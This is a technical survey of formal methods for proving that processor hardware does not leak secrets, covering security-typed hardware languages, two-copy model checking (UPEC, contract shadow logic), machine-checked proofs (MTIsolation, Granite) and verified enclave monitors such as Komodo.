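This line leaks the key, yet an ordinary type checker accepts it. The three planted circuits failed only because the key reached the output by a path that no exception covered. Deng and colleagues' tool counts declassifications so that users can compare the total with what they expect, but the count here would be one, as expected, so the comparison would not reveal the leak.

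SecVerilog and its variants have the same kind of exception, which *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) calls "downgrading" syntax. The TrustZone prototype used this syntax to communicate between security levels, with no restriction on what information could be released.

HyperFlow's RTL contains 38 downgraded expressions, 32 of which belong to the new instructions that change labels, move data between levels or call code at another level. Two others cover a cache message that may still be waiting when the label drops, and they are harmless only if the software has already flushed the cache. The researchers' noninterference theorem applies to circuits without downgrades, so they conclude that an insecure flow in HyperFlow can arise only from these expressions. A reviewer still has to check them, but that is much less to read than the whole processor.

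HyperFlow also restricts who can cause a release. For each owner of a secret, declassification must satisfy

    old secrecy ≤ max(new secrecy, min(trust in program, trust in data))

In the simplest case, every quantity is 0 or 1. Making a secret public lowers its secrecy from 1 to 0, so the owner must trust both the program that releases the data and the data itself. If the rule required trust only in the program, an outsider could tamper with the data and get a trusted program to release something else.

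This would help a host whose inspector chooses the threshold for a measurement. The host doesn't trust the threshold, so it can't trust an answer computed from it, and the processor blocks the host's program from releasing the answer. The program first has to endorse the threshold, which means explicitly marking it as trusted. The endorsement is a natural place to check that the parties agreed on the threshold and that the inspector has not used up its questions.

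Endorsement is also limited to data that its supplier can read. For example, a login program might compare a guess with a secret password. An attacker who can't read the password but can copy it into the guess field would always get in. The rule prevents the program from endorsing that guess.

Ferraiuolo and colleagues tried these rules on an example with two parties who distrust each other. A user, Bob, sends his financial data to a tax preparer, whose program combines it with the preparer's proprietary data. Both parties' secrecy restrictions then apply to the result. The program can lift the preparer's restriction but not Bob's, so it can return the tax form only to Bob. Both parties must trust a small program that assigns the labels.

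These rules don't limit how much information an owner's own program releases. They would still allow a light that leaks the measurement by flickering, because the host trusts both the program and the data. Ferraiuolo and colleagues had not yet proved that ChiselFlow enforces its restrictions on downgrades, and they describe it as an open problem how to state such a guarantee when timing matters.

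## Model checking existing processor designs: UPEC and its successors

A model checker can take a finished RTL design as it is. The user only has to specify which data is secret, which signals an outsider can observe, and any assumptions about the inputs. Security-typed languages, by contrast, require someone to label the design and justify every exception.

### Two copies of one design

The usual method is two-copy checking, also called self-composition. Two copies of the circuit receive the same public inputs but may hold different secrets. A small added circuit compares their observable outputs, and the model checker searches for a run in which they differ.

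The method needs two copies of the design because a leak is a difference between two runs, and model checkers look for bad states of a single machine. Joining the copies turns the two runs into one run of a larger machine. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) credits Barthe and two co-authors with introducing this method, self-composition, in 2004. Self-composition avoids the false alarms of gate-level labels because the solver works with the actual values on the wires.

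The drawback is that adding a second copy of the processor squares the number of possible states. In the SecIC3 benchmark, a pair of Rocket processors, the in-order RISC-V design on which HyperFlow is based, has 9,026 one-bit registers and therefore 2^9026 possible states, too many for any computer to visit one by one.

Modern model checkers look instead for an inductive invariant, a statement about the circuit's state that meets three conditions:

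- It is true when the circuit starts.
- If it is true on one cycle, it is true on the next.
- Whenever it is true, the observable outputs agree.

Suppose an output register r loads a public value when a selector s is 0 and a secret when s is 1, and other logic keeps s at 0. The statement "r is the same in both copies" meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because it allows s = 1, in which case the two copies of r would load different secrets on the next cycle. Adding "s is 0 in both copies" to the statement fixes this.

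Finding an invariant can take days, but checking one is much easier. A host could therefore give the inspector the invariant, and the inspector could check the three conditions with its own solver.

### UPEC: starting from any state

Fadiheh, Stoffel and colleagues (2018), in *Processor Hardware Security Vulnerabilities and their Detection by Unique Program Execution Checking*, applied two-copy checking to a whole processor with its caches. In their method, UPEC, the two copies run the same program, and their memories differ only at one protected location that the program may not read. The program itself is left open, so the solver searches for any program that could expose the secret. Simplified, the property is:

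    if    the protection is on and state1 = state2 at cycle t
    then  state1 = state2 at cycles t+1, t+2, ..., t+k

UPEC begins in an arbitrary state that is the same in both copies except for the secret. This covers every possible preparation at once, so a short window is often enough to expose a leak. A search from reset might need thousands of cycles to fill the caches and queues that a leak depends on. The researchers made the window at least as long as the longest memory transaction, which in Rocket was 5 cycles when the cache held the secret and 34 when it didn't.

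An arbitrary state may be one that the processor can never reach, such as a queue marked both empty and full. This can cause false alarms, but fewer than one might expect, because both copies start in the same impossible state and mostly misbehave in the same way. The exceptions involve the places where the secret is stored. Engineers therefore add four assumptions:

- No access to the secret is under way at the start.
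- The cache follows its communication protocol.
- Both caches return the same data for every other address.
- The operating system never loads the secret itself, except in instructions that the processor will discard.

Fadiheh and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold if the processor and the operating system are correct. A host and an inspector would need separate evidence that both are correct.

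If the copies come to differ in a register that programs can see, the design leaks. A difference in a hidden register, such as a pipeline buffer, may be harmless because the processor might clear the buffer before the secret spreads. An engineer has to examine each such difference, identify the condition that blocks the secret, and use the solver to prove that the condition always holds. These conditions are the main invariants that UPEC's users have to supply.

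When the secret was in Rocket's cache, UPEC produced 20 warnings involving 23 registers. The solver ran for three hours, and the engineers spent ten person-days. When the secret was only in main memory, UPEC produced no warnings and the proof took 35 minutes. Fadiheh and colleagues concluded that the original Rocket had no covert channel of this kind.

### Leaks in simple and complex processors

UPEC found an ordinary bug in Rocket. RISC-V software can lock the boundaries of a protected memory range until the next reboot, but Rocket still let privileged software move the start of a locked range. Rocket's developers have fixed the bug.

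The researchers then changed 17 of Rocket's roughly 250,000 lines of RTL so that some data bypassed a buffer in the cache. The change made the processor faster, and the new version passed all the standard tests, but it also opened a leak that they called Orc. The attack requires the cache to hold a copy of the secret, and it works as follows:

1. The attacker writes to an address of its own, chosen to fall on one of 256 cache lines.
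2. Its next instruction tries to load a secret byte. The processor will reject this, but only a few cycles later.
3. Meanwhile, a third instruction uses the secret byte as an address. If this address falls on the same cache line as the unfinished write, the processor has to wait for the write.
4. The processor discards the second and third instructions, but the delay shows whether the attacker chose the right line.

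The attack reveals the byte in at most 256 attempts and doesn't use branch prediction or out-of-order execution. UPEC produced the first warning after one minute, with a two-cycle window, and found the complete leak after three minutes, with a four-cycle window.

The researchers planted this leak, so it shows only that a reasonable optimization can create one in a simple processor. A later leak in CHERIoT-Ibex, a small in-order core, is stronger evidence. *VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extended UPEC to CHERI processors, which check in hardware that each pointer stays within its permitted memory, and showed that a program on CHERIoT-Ibex could test for particular bits of data outside its own compartment. A fix is available, according to the Kaiserslautern group's list of its findings (RPTU, *Unique Program Execution Checking*).

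Processors that execute instructions based on guesses have more ways to leak data. In a Spectre attack, a wrong guess about a branch makes the processor briefly execute instructions that load a secret and use it as a memory address. The processor then discards these instructions, but the data they fetched stays in the cache, so the attacker can time later reads to work out the address and, from it, the secret. *Survey of Transient Execution Attacks* (2020) uses the term "transient execution" for this brief execution. Like Orc, the related Meltdown attack exploits the delay before the processor rejects a forbidden read.

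*An Exhaustive Approach to Detecting Transient Execution Side Channels in RTL Designs* (Fadiheh, Wezel and colleagues, 2021) extended UPEC to out-of-order processors, including BOOM, and found two new attack scenarios. RPTU lists several Spectre variants in the second version of BOOM. Some leak through the cache, and others through competition for the port that writes results into registers or for the unit that translates addresses. In the third version, 29 instructions could leak a secret, including ordinary loads, branches and divisions. A fix exists for the third version, but the list gives none for the second.

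Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, used a variant of UPEC to identify which instructions take the same time whatever data they process. They divided a circuit's inputs and outputs into data, such as the operands of a multiplication, and control signals, such as the one that marks a result as ready. They required that the control outputs depend only on the control inputs, and proved that checking a suitable property over one clock cycle, from an arbitrary state, is equivalent to checking this requirement over runs of unlimited length.

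The check found data-dependent timing in Ibex, a RISC-V core that other engineers had already verified extensively. Deutschmann and colleagues describe it as a potential but preventable vulnerability. They also found that even a simple instruction such as a logical shift may vary in timing. RPTU reports data-dependent timing for all division, load, store, jump and branch instructions in two other RISC-V cores, BOOM and CVA6. The usual contract for cryptography allows much of this variation, but programmers still need a reliable list of safe instructions. This kind of check can produce one for each processor.

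### Leakage contracts

A program that branches on a password may leak it on any processor, so a proof about the processor has to exclude leaks that are the program's own fault. A leakage contract does this. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, use this form, where P is any program, M is public data, and S and S′ are any two values of the secret data:

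    if    ISA(P, M, S) = ISA(P, M, S′)
    then  chip(P, M, S) = chip(P, M, S′)

Here the function ISA gives what the program reveals on an idealized machine that executes one instruction at a time, in order, and chip gives what an attacker can observe on the real design. In the experiments, the attacker could observe the sequence of addresses on the memory bus and the time at which each instruction completed. If a program leaks nothing at the instruction level, the processor must not introduce a leak.

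This is the declassification formula with ISA in place of d, so the protection depends on what ISA includes. Under the "sandboxing" contract, ISA includes every value the program loads, so the guarantee protects secrets that the program never loads. The "constant-time" contract is the usual one for cryptography. Its ISA includes branch conditions, memory addresses and the operands of multiplications, so it also protects secrets that a program loads but keeps out of those places. Spectre breaks the sandboxing contract because, after a wrong guess, the chip loads a secret that the program never loads when it runs in order.

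### Contract Shadow Logic

Checking a contract directly takes four machines, two idealized ones for the "if" line and two real ones for the "then" line. Tan and colleagues removed the idealized pair. If a processor implements its instruction set correctly, the instructions it completes form the same record that the idealized machine would produce. The team therefore added monitoring circuits, called shadow logic, that read this record from the two real machines. Engineers can remove these circuits before manufacture. Writing them took 3 to 10 hours per processor.

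The method thus presupposes functional correctness, which Lee and Kang proved for their own design but which most processors lack a proof of. The results for the sandboxing contract were:

| Design | Lines of Verilog | Four machines | With shadow logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodor, in-order | 2,700 | no answer in 7 days | proof |
| SimpleOoO with a defence | about 1,000 | no answer in 7 days | proof in 151 minutes |
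| SimpleOoO without it | 1,000 | attack | attack in 2 seconds |
| Ridecore, out-of-order | 8,100 | attack | attack |
| BOOM, out-of-order | 136,000 | not tried | attack in 120 minutes |

SimpleOoO is a toy processor with only four kinds of instruction. Its reorder buffer, which holds unfinished instructions so that they complete in program order, has four entries.

The BOOM attack loads a secret from a misaligned address and uses it as another address before the processor raises an exception. When the researchers excluded misaligned addresses, the solver took 8.7 hours to find another attack, which used illegal memory accesses. A separate search under the constant-time contract found an attack that used branch prediction. After the researchers excluded these too, the solver reached no result within 24 hours, so BOOM may have further leaks. Tan and colleagues note that UPEC's published prototype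 could not have found the attacks based on exceptions, because it requires users to specify the source of incorrect speculation in advance and considers only branches.

They also tested five Spectre defences on SimpleOoO, and the slowest proof took 45 hours. Two of the defences prevent later instructions from using newly loaded data too early. Both satisfied the sandboxing contract, but under the constant-time contract the solver found attacks on both in under a second. The constant-time contract lets programs keep secrets in registers, and these defences don't protect secrets there. A claim that a chip is "secure against Spectre" is therefore incomplete unless it names the contract.

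Proof times grew exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer, and realistic processors have buffers with more than 100 entries. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reduced version already has the essential security features of the full-size machine. But they needed eight entries instead of four to expose the leaks in one of the five defences, so checking only the four-entry version could have missed them.

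### Invariants for out-of-order processors

In *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design* (2026), Dong, Wang and colleagues examined what the solver computes during this time. They ran it for an hour on SmallBOOM, BOOM's smallest standard configuration, and sorted the candidate invariants it produced. More than 70% described how a single copy works, for example how entries in its reorder buffer relate to each other. Most of these didn't contribute to the security proof, which also needs facts about when the two copies agree.

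Their remedy replaces the contents of a complicated module, in both copies, with a single bit that records whether the two modules have received identical inputs on every cycle so far. While they have, their outputs must agree. After any difference, the outputs may take any values. The real modules always satisfy this rule, because identical circuits with identical input histories are in the same state. Any security proof that works with the replacement therefore also holds for the real design.

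This rule is sometimes too loose. For example, an adder's timing should depend on when its inputs arrive but not on their values, so the researchers use a stricter rule for it. The solver must separately prove that the real adder satisfies the stricter rule.

| BOOM configuration | Safe instructions only | Sandboxing contract, with a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 seconds | 2 min 57 s |
| Medium | 3 min 27 s | 13 min 6 s |
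| Large | 7 min 12 s | 38 min 19 s |
| Mega | 15 min 24 s | 2 h 51 min |

The first column covers programs that use only instructions from a safe set, with secrets in the registers. Without the replacements, the solver returned no result for SmallBOOM within 24 hours.

The second column also required a change to the processor. The defence keeps newly loaded data in a queue until the load instruction completes. Dong and colleagues numbered the queue's entries the same way as the reorder buffer's, so security no longer depends on the buffer completing instructions in the right order. The solver then did not have to prove that it does, which is hard.

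This defence made SmallBOOM 28.0% slower on average. A more selective one, which withholds data only from instructions that could leak it, made it 22.7% slower, but the researchers couldn't prove it secure for any standard configuration. They proved it only for TinyBOOM, which has a four-entry reorder buffer. That proof took 12.5 hours and relied on several unproved assumptions, including that no two unfinished instructions share a number. For an inspection device, a proof could easily justify the first defence's extra slowdown, but a cloud provider might not accept it.

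The proofs cover BOOM's core. They treat the data returned by its load-store unit as arbitrary inputs, so they do not cover leaks that arise in the caches.

### Solvers that use the symmetry between the copies

The circuit given to the solver consists of two copies of the same design, but general-purpose solvers don't use this fact. Tan and colleagues modified two open-source solvers to do so. When their version, SecIC3, proves that the first copy can't enter some state, it records the same conclusion for the second copy without a separate proof. It also adds one bit for each register to indicate whether the register's values in the two copies differ. Proving that two 64-bit registers always agree normally takes at least 128 steps, two for each bit, and the added bit can reduce this to one.

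Their benchmark contains ten open-source designs, from a small greatest-common-divisor calculator to Rocket. All ten have constant timing only when their inputs are restricted. Sodor's program, for example, may not contain branches. SecIC3 solved eight designs within the one-hour limit, between 2.0 and 49.3 times as fast as the better of the two original solvers. The number of gates did not predict difficulty well. SecIC3 needed 1.9 seconds for a secure enclave with about 1.2 million gates in its two copies, but it couldn't finish a floating-point divider or a floating-point multiplier with 18,128.

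The divider needed a different kind of invariant. A register may hold leftover secret-dependent values between operations, which are harmless if nothing uses them, so requiring the copies to always agree is too strict. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Equivalence Predicates for Scalable Formal Hardware Information-Flow Verification*, require agreement only in particular control states, such as while an operation is running. Their program derives candidate conditions from failed proof attempts. The solver uses a condition only after proving that the copies can't differ while the condition holds.

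They tested this on SecIC3's ten designs and two of their own, with a 30-minute limit. It solved two designs that SecIC3 could not, the divider and one of the new ones, in 34.2 to 89.5 seconds depending on the solver. Other proofs became up to 10.8 times as fast, but the proof for Rocket slowed from 5.4 seconds to more than two minutes on one of the solvers. The multiplier remained unsolved.

### Splitting proofs with a language model

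An experienced engineer can often see which part of a circuit makes a proof hard. *SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for this task. The model reads the RTL and a summary of the problem, then proposes how to split the proof. It can simplify a block, add a relation between the two copies, or do both.

To simplify a block, the model proposes a law that the block obeys. Some cryptographic circuits split each secret into random parts that only together give its value. The individual parts in a multiplier of this kind differ between the two copies, but the proof needs only one law, that the recombined output is the product of the recombined inputs. The solver then has two tasks:

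1. Prove that the real block obeys the law.
2. Prove the security property with the block replaced by one that may do anything the law allows.

The first proof fails if the model generates a false law, and the second fails if the law is true but too weak. If both proofs succeed, the original design is also secure, because the real block is one of the possibilities the second proof covers.

A proposed relation, such as "both copies are always in the same round of the cipher", is equally safe because the solver has to prove it together with the security property on the real pair of circuits. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, much as a proof assistant's kernel rejects bad steps in AI-written software proofs.

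This argument holds only if the solver is given the right questions. The model also writes some of the files that state the two tasks, so a conventional program checks that those files don't alter the security property or add assumptions. The solver must also reject a deliberately false law and find a planted leak. These tests can expose a faulty set-up but can't rule out every fault, so the checking program belongs in the trusted computing base.

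On nine benchmarks, the accepted splits made proofs between 3.7 and 603 times as fast where the original solver finished. Two others went from no answer in 12 hours to a proof in under a minute. One was a small cipher that needed both kinds of split, and the other was Ibex. The Ibex proof shows only that a secret word in memory doesn't affect the pattern of memory accesses for one fixed constant-time program. The times exclude running the language model, which took about 25 seconds per attempt and usually one to four attempts. With a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, six of nine first proposals led to a proof, and all nine did after feedback from the solver.

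### Processors still beyond full proof

Automatic proof is now feasible for small in-order processors such as Sodor and Rocket, at least for one stated property at a time. That may be enough for an inspection device, which does not need a fast processor.

The largest out-of-order design with a complete proof is MegaBOOM's core with the conservative defence. BOOM with the selective defence remains unproved at every standard size. Dong and colleagues attribute this to invariants that span several modules, which their replacements don't simplify. None of these papers reports a full proof of a commercial server processor, so an agreement about AI data centres could not rely on such a proof for the machines that do the computing. Proof assistants, which the designers of the Granite processor used, avoid the search through states but require someone to write the proof.

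## Machine-checked proofs of whole processors: MTIsolation and Granite

In a proof assistant, a designer can prove a fact about a queue or a multiplier once and reuse it, whereas a solver may have to search through the component's states again each time. Lau used this approach in Rocq to develop two methods for small RISC-V designs. MTIsolation, short for "microarchitectural timing isolation", keeps programs on a shared machine from observing or disturbing each other. A program can still reveal its own secrets by how long it runs, and Granite addresses that problem on a processor that runs a single thread.

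### One machine that behaves like several

Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, require that programs on the same machine behave, as far as anyone can observe, as if each had its own machine and could communicate only through a stated interface. An attacker on the same chip then learns nothing that it couldn't learn from another computer. For a chip with two cores, the requirement has this form:

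    there exist machines M0 and M1 such that, for every outside world W,
    outputs(chip, W) = combined outputs(M0, M1, W) on every clock cycle

M0 starts with the first program's memory and registers and the value of a cycle counter, and it receives only that program's inputs. The same is true of M1 and the second program. Otherwise, M0 and M1 can be any machines, fast or slow.

Suppose the two programs share a cache, and the second pushes out an entry that the first needs, delaying the first program's next output by twenty cycles. No choice of M0 can reproduce this delay, because M0 receives no information about the second program, so the chip fails the requirement. The requirement isn't specific to caches, so it also excludes leaks through components that nobody has thought to check.

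When a core switches programs, the specification discards the old machine and starts a new one. The new machine receives only what is on an explicit list: its memory regions, the contents of the registers and the cycle counter. The list leaves out the branch predictor, so its history can't affect the new program's timing. It includes the registers because programs use them to pass arguments to each other, so a program has to clear its secrets from them before the switch.

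The specification also allows a small leak. A program can't start while another holds memory it needs, so the wait reveals that the other program is running.

### Partitioning and purging

The verified chip has two cores with four-stage pipelines, a shared memory and a circuit called the security monitor. Each enclave owns certain regions of memory, and the security monitor blocks its requests to any others. The cores share one memory port and take turns using it on a fixed schedule. If a core has nothing to fetch during its turn, the turn goes unused.

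A smaller design shows why resources sometimes have to stand idle. It has two f units and two g units, and each job uses an f and then a g. If the machine started a third job as soon as another job moved from f to g, the third job might finish with f while both g units were busy, and its wait would reveal how long the other jobs take. The secure design therefore reserves an f and a g for each job from start to finish.

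While partitioning separates programs that run at the same time, purging separates programs that run one after another on the same core. Before a switch, the core finishes or discards its unfinished instructions, and the memory system empties its queues and invalidates its caches. A queue counts as empty when the pointers to its first and last entries coincide, even if old data remains in its registers, so the proof has to show that such leftover data never affects later behavior. The proof excludes physical attacks, so it doesn't rule out someone opening the chip and reading that data.

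Lau built M0 from the chip's own design by removing the parts that serve only the other core, or proving that they have no effect. The proof shows that if the chip and the separate machines are in matching states on one cycle, they also match on the next. Induction extends this to runs of any length.

This argument doesn't require the cores to compute correctly, so a core that gets every addition wrong can still be perfectly isolated. That leaves much less to prove, but an inspector who needs a correct answer would need a separate proof of correctness.

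### A cache flush that fails after 256 switches

The verified chip invalidates its caches one line at a time, which slows down every switch. Lau considers a faster scheme for a cache that copies each write to main memory immediately. The cache keeps a counter, and each line stores the counter's value from when the line was filled. A line is valid only if its valid bit is set and its stored value matches the current counter, so the chip can flush the whole cache in one cycle by adding 1 to the counter.

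With an 8-bit counter, this can happen:

1. Program A runs while the counter is 3 and leaves behind lines marked 3.
2. At the next switch, the counter becomes 4, so A's lines are no longer valid.
3. The counter continues to 255 and then returns to 0.
4. After 256 switches, it is 3 again, and any of A's lines that nothing has overwritten become valid.

The program that runs next starts with a cache whose contents depend on A. A test with 100 switches would miss this failure, which with a 32-bit counter would first appear after about 4.3 billion switches. A model checker that searches a limited number of cycles could also miss it. The specification rules it out because a new machine receives nothing from A's cache. The proof would fail at the one step where the designer must show that no old line carries the counter's next value.

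Clearing all the valid bits before the counter overflows restores isolation, but the extra clearing changes a program's running time, and when it happens depends on the number of earlier switches. The specification would have to add the counter to the list of things a new machine receives, and its readers would have to accept that programs can learn how many switches have occurred. In an inspection, that number might reveal how many measurements the host had made.

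### Size, effort and unverified steps

Lau and colleagues report these sizes, in lines of code:

| Version | Design | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cores, simple memory | 2,410 | 280 | 13,050 |
| With a better branch predictor | 2,750 | 280 | 13,050 |
| With caches | 2,850 | 280 | 17,750 |

The branch predictor took about a day and required no changes to the specification or the Rocq proof. The caches took three to four weeks, mostly because the memory system needed stronger invariants. The proofs about the cores and the security monitor stayed the same.

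Part of the proof is outside Rocq. The designers wrote the chip in Kôika, a hardware language in which a design consists of rules that appear to execute one at a time. Kôika has a formal definition in Rocq that covers timing cycle by cycle, and its compiler to circuits has a machine-checked proof. But one rule can block another by using the same register earlier in the cycle, so a proof about one rule has to account for the others, which made direct proofs laborious. The smaller job-running design, which Lau and colleagues proved entirely in Rocq, needed 6,600 lines of proof for 630 lines of design.

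The processor's proof uses Rocq to reduce isolation to facts about a single clock cycle, which Z3, an automatic solver, then checks. Most queries took less than a second. Rocq's kernel doesn't check Z3's answers, which enter the proof as assumptions. An unverified program also translates the Kôika design into a closely related language for the proof, and another step turns the facts into formulas for Z3. A mistake in any of these steps could give Rocq a false assumption, and the kernel would accept everything that followed from it. Running the formulas through a second solver could catch a wrong answer from Z3, but not an error in the translation.

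### A multiplier whose timing may vary

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, prove both that a processor computes correctly and that its timing reveals only what its leakage contract permits. They illustrate the method with the multiplier that finishes early when an operand is zero. Its specification has to accept this shortcut and many other designs, but reject any whose timing depends on secrets in some other way. In simplified form, it defines when a result is ready:

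    ready = false                      if no request is waiting
    ready = driver(public history)     otherwise

The public history records every request, every removal of a result and every clock tick. For each request, it includes only one bit about the operands, showing whether either is zero. The driver can be any fixed function the designer chooses.

The requests 2 × 3 and 200 × 300 produce the same public history, so the driver must make both results ready on the same cycle. A multiplier that finishes sooner for small numbers therefore has no suitable driver and fails. A multiplier that returns its result immediately when an operand is zero passes, and so does one that slows down after every tenth request, because the history shows whether an operand is zero and how many requests have been made.

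The order of the words "there exists" and "for all" decides whether this requirement protects anything:

    there exists a driver such that, for all operands, the timing matches
    for all operands, there exists a driver such that the timing matches

The first line is the actual requirement. The second would accept every leaky multiplier, because it allows a fast driver for small numbers and a slow one for large numbers. A dishonest designer could hide a leak by swapping the two phrases, but a careful reader would spot the swap, since it is confined to a single line.

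The driver also handles choices other than delays. RISC-V gives a processor some freedom over which instruction it finishes before responding to an interrupt from an outside device. An ordinary correctness proof would accept a chip that responds immediately if a secret bit is 1 and one instruction later if it is 0. Granite's driver must make the choice without access to secrets, so this chip would fail verification.

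Granite's proof leaves some outputs unrestricted. The processor has wires that carry data to other devices and separate wires that signal when the data is valid. Granite's observer sees the signalling wires but not the data wires, and when the signal is off, the data wires may carry anything, including secrets. The receiving device is supposed to ignore the data wires at those times, but an inspector looking for leaks would have good reason to read them. An inspection device would therefore need either another circuit to block those wires or a stronger theorem.

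### The shadow core

To prove that a whole processor's timing depends only on public information, Lau and colleagues construct a shadow core, a copy of the real design that exists only in the proof and has no access to the secrets. It runs the same program, but its data memory starts with dummy values such as zeros.

Left alone, it would soon take different branches from the real core. The proof therefore gives it the information that the contract allows the real core to reveal:

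- whether each branch is taken
- the address of each load and store
- whether either operand of a multiplication is zero
- new values for certain interrupt settings.

Suppose the real core multiplies a secret key of 7 by 5 and stores the result at address 100. The shadow core doesn't receive the key, but it does receive the fact that neither operand is zero, so it multiplies two fixed nonzero numbers, which takes equally long. It then stores its own, wrong result at address 100. This store also takes equally long because, in the memory model, timing can depend on addresses but not on stored values. If the shadow core matches the real one on every cycle, the secrets can't have influenced the timing.

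The proof of this match again needs only one cycle. The two cores may hold different data, but their queues must be equally full, their branch predictors must be in the same state, and their requests to the multiplier and memory must have the same public history.

The shadow core receives information about an instruction only once no earlier instruction can cancel it. In a Spectre attack, a cancelled instruction uses a secret as an address. That address never reaches the shadow core, so if it affected the real core's timing, the two cores would diverge and the proof would fail. To avoid this, Granite's core fetches and decodes instructions along a guessed path, but an instruction moves through the execute stage only after all older ones have finished. The proof is complete, but this core does far less speculative work than BOOM.

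### From a Salsa20 program to the circuit

Granite's processor theorem covers every program, unlike Parfait's proofs, which concern one program on one processor. To get a guarantee about real software, Lau and colleagues took an existing C implementation of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, and followed it down to the circuit:

1. A standard compiler turned the C code into RISC-V machine code.
2. An analysis program went through the machine code with the key and the message marked as secret. It would have rejected any branch, memory address or multiplication that depended on them. This took less than a second.
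3. A Rocq proof shows that any program the analysis accepts reveals no secrets under the contract.
4. The processor proof shows that the hardware's timing reveals nothing beyond the contract.
5. Further proofs connect this processor to the version written in Quartz, a hardware language that Lau's group designed for proofs.
6. A 200-line program prints the Quartz design in SystemVerilog.

In Quartz, every read of a register returns the latest value written to it, so the hidden conflicts between Kôika's rules don't arise. Designers can therefore verify one component at a time and replace it with its specification in the larger proof.

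The resulting theorem is plain noninterference for the key and the message, over any number of clock cycles. The compiler doesn't have to be correct, because the analysis checks the compiled machine code. The contract doesn't need to be trusted either. It is only an intermediate step, so the theorem about the circuit would still hold even if the contract misdescribed a RISC-V instruction. The rest of the processor's trusted computing base stays the same, including the model of memory and the program that prints SystemVerilog.

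The memory model is a substantial assumption. A real memory that compressed its contents, for example, might respond faster for some values than for others. Lau did not prove the printing program correct because SystemVerilog has no sufficiently complete formal definition, but the program is 200 lines long, short enough for both sides to read.

The theorem also doesn't show that the program encrypts anything. The processor proof guarantees that the machine code does what its instructions specify, but showing that those instructions implement Salsa20 would take another proof.

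### Checking a design by reading its theorem

Lau argues that people should be able to review a verified system by reading only the theorem statement, not the implementation. Many other methods don't allow this. To review HyperFlow, for example, readers have to examine the exceptions in its source code. The model checkers that assume functional correctness take their record of completed instructions from signals inside the processor, so readers need to know that those signals mean what the designer says they do.

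This matters most to someone who thinks the designer may be cheating. Suppose the host's engineers hide a circuit in Granite's processor that delays an output whenever a secret bit is 1. The shadow core can't reproduce the delay, so the proof fails. The engineers can't get around this with a misleading driver or shadow core, because a bad choice of either only makes the theorem impossible to prove. They would have to weaken the theorem's statement, perhaps by leaving a wire out of the observer's view, and the inspector can check for that.

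The inspector needs to read more than the final line, because a theorem can depend on definitions elsewhere and on assumptions like those that MTIsolation takes from Z3. Rocq can list a theorem's unproved assumptions, which makes them hard to hide, but the list doesn't show whether they are true.

Changes to the design are also easier to review. Adding a branch predictor to Granite's processor took less than a day and did not change the contract. Lau and colleagues also verified a different processor, with three stages. This required a largely new proof but no meaningful changes to the contract. Adding exceptions and interrupts did require changes to the contract, because they alter what a program can do.

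### Small cores only

Both methods have so far produced proofs only for small processors that execute instructions in order. Granite's processor supports a subset of RISC-V instructions, and its programs can't modify their own code. Lau and colleagues confirmed that standard tools can synthesize the processor for an FPGA, but they did not build it into a complete system and test it on one.

The proofs also assume a single clock. Many chips have regions with separate clocks, and Lau writes that it isn't clear how to extend Granite to them, because its proofs rely on the circuit being deterministic. A simple inspection device could run on one clock, but it might have to exchange data with a detector that runs on another.

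No one has yet combined the two methods. Even a program with constant timing could leak on an isolated machine if the time needed to purge the caches depended on what the program had stored in them. Combining the methods would require adding a purge instruction to Granite's processor and proving that each component behaves like new afterwards. Until then, no single theorem can provide both guarantees for a device that runs the host's and the inspector's programs on the same chip.

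## Verified monitors: Komodo and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

MTIsolation and Granite work on processors designed with a proof in mind. Developers who must use a commercial processor can instead put the isolation rules in a small privileged program, called a monitor, and prove it correct. The monitor creates enclaves, which are programs isolated from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. The proof covers the monitor's code but assumes that the processor works correctly.

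### Why take enclaves out of the hardware

Intel's SGX, the first commercial enclave system of this kind, is built into the processor. In *Komodo*, Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) argue that only part of SGX needs to be in hardware. Encrypting memory and checking every memory access belong there because they have to be fast, but creating and managing enclaves is mostly bookkeeping, which doesn't have to be. For example, when SGX adds a page (a fixed-size block of memory) to an enclave, it must check that the page is free and that the enclave is still under construction, update two records, and make sure no other core is claiming the same page. Intel's patents suggest that SGX does this in microcode, a program inside the processor that outsiders can't inspect. Intel has verified abstract models of SGX, but Ferraiuolo and colleagues found no formal connection between those models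 and the chip.

Hardware also changes slowly. In October 2014 Intel specified a second version of SGX that lets enclaves manage their memory while running. Three years later, Intel had not announced a processor that supported it. Security fixes can be delayed in the same way. On SGX, a malicious operating system can make an enclave's pages temporarily unavailable and learn secrets from the order in which the enclave accesses them. With a software monitor, the developers could fix such a flaw in an update.

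The monitor still needs four things from the hardware:

- memory that the operating system and other devices can't reach
- a protected mode for the monitor and a less privileged one for enclaves
- a way to prove to outsiders which monitor the machine started
- a source of random numbers.

The requirements for the first item depend on the attacker. If the attacker might probe the memory chips, as in attacks that later broke commercial enclaves, the memory must be encrypted or located on the processor chip. Otherwise, a filter that blocks access to forbidden addresses is enough.

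Komodo's monitor and enclaves run in the secure world of ARM's TrustZone, and the operating system runs in the normal world. Ferraiuolo and others verified a simplified version of TrustZone at the hardware level in the same year.

### An enclave's life in Komodo

The operating system still decides which pages an enclave gets and when it runs. The monitor checks each request against a table that records, for every protected page, whether it is free and, if not, what it holds and which enclave owns it. An enclave goes through these stages:

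1. **Create.** The operating system calls InitAddrspace with the numbers of two free pages, and the monitor records them as a new, empty enclave.
2. **Add memory.** MapSecure copies the enclave's code and data into protected pages. MapInsecure adds pages that the operating system can also read, for communication. InitThread sets the address where the program will begin.
3. **Finalise.** The monitor computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything loaded so far, including the addresses, the permissions and the starting point. Only then can the enclave run.
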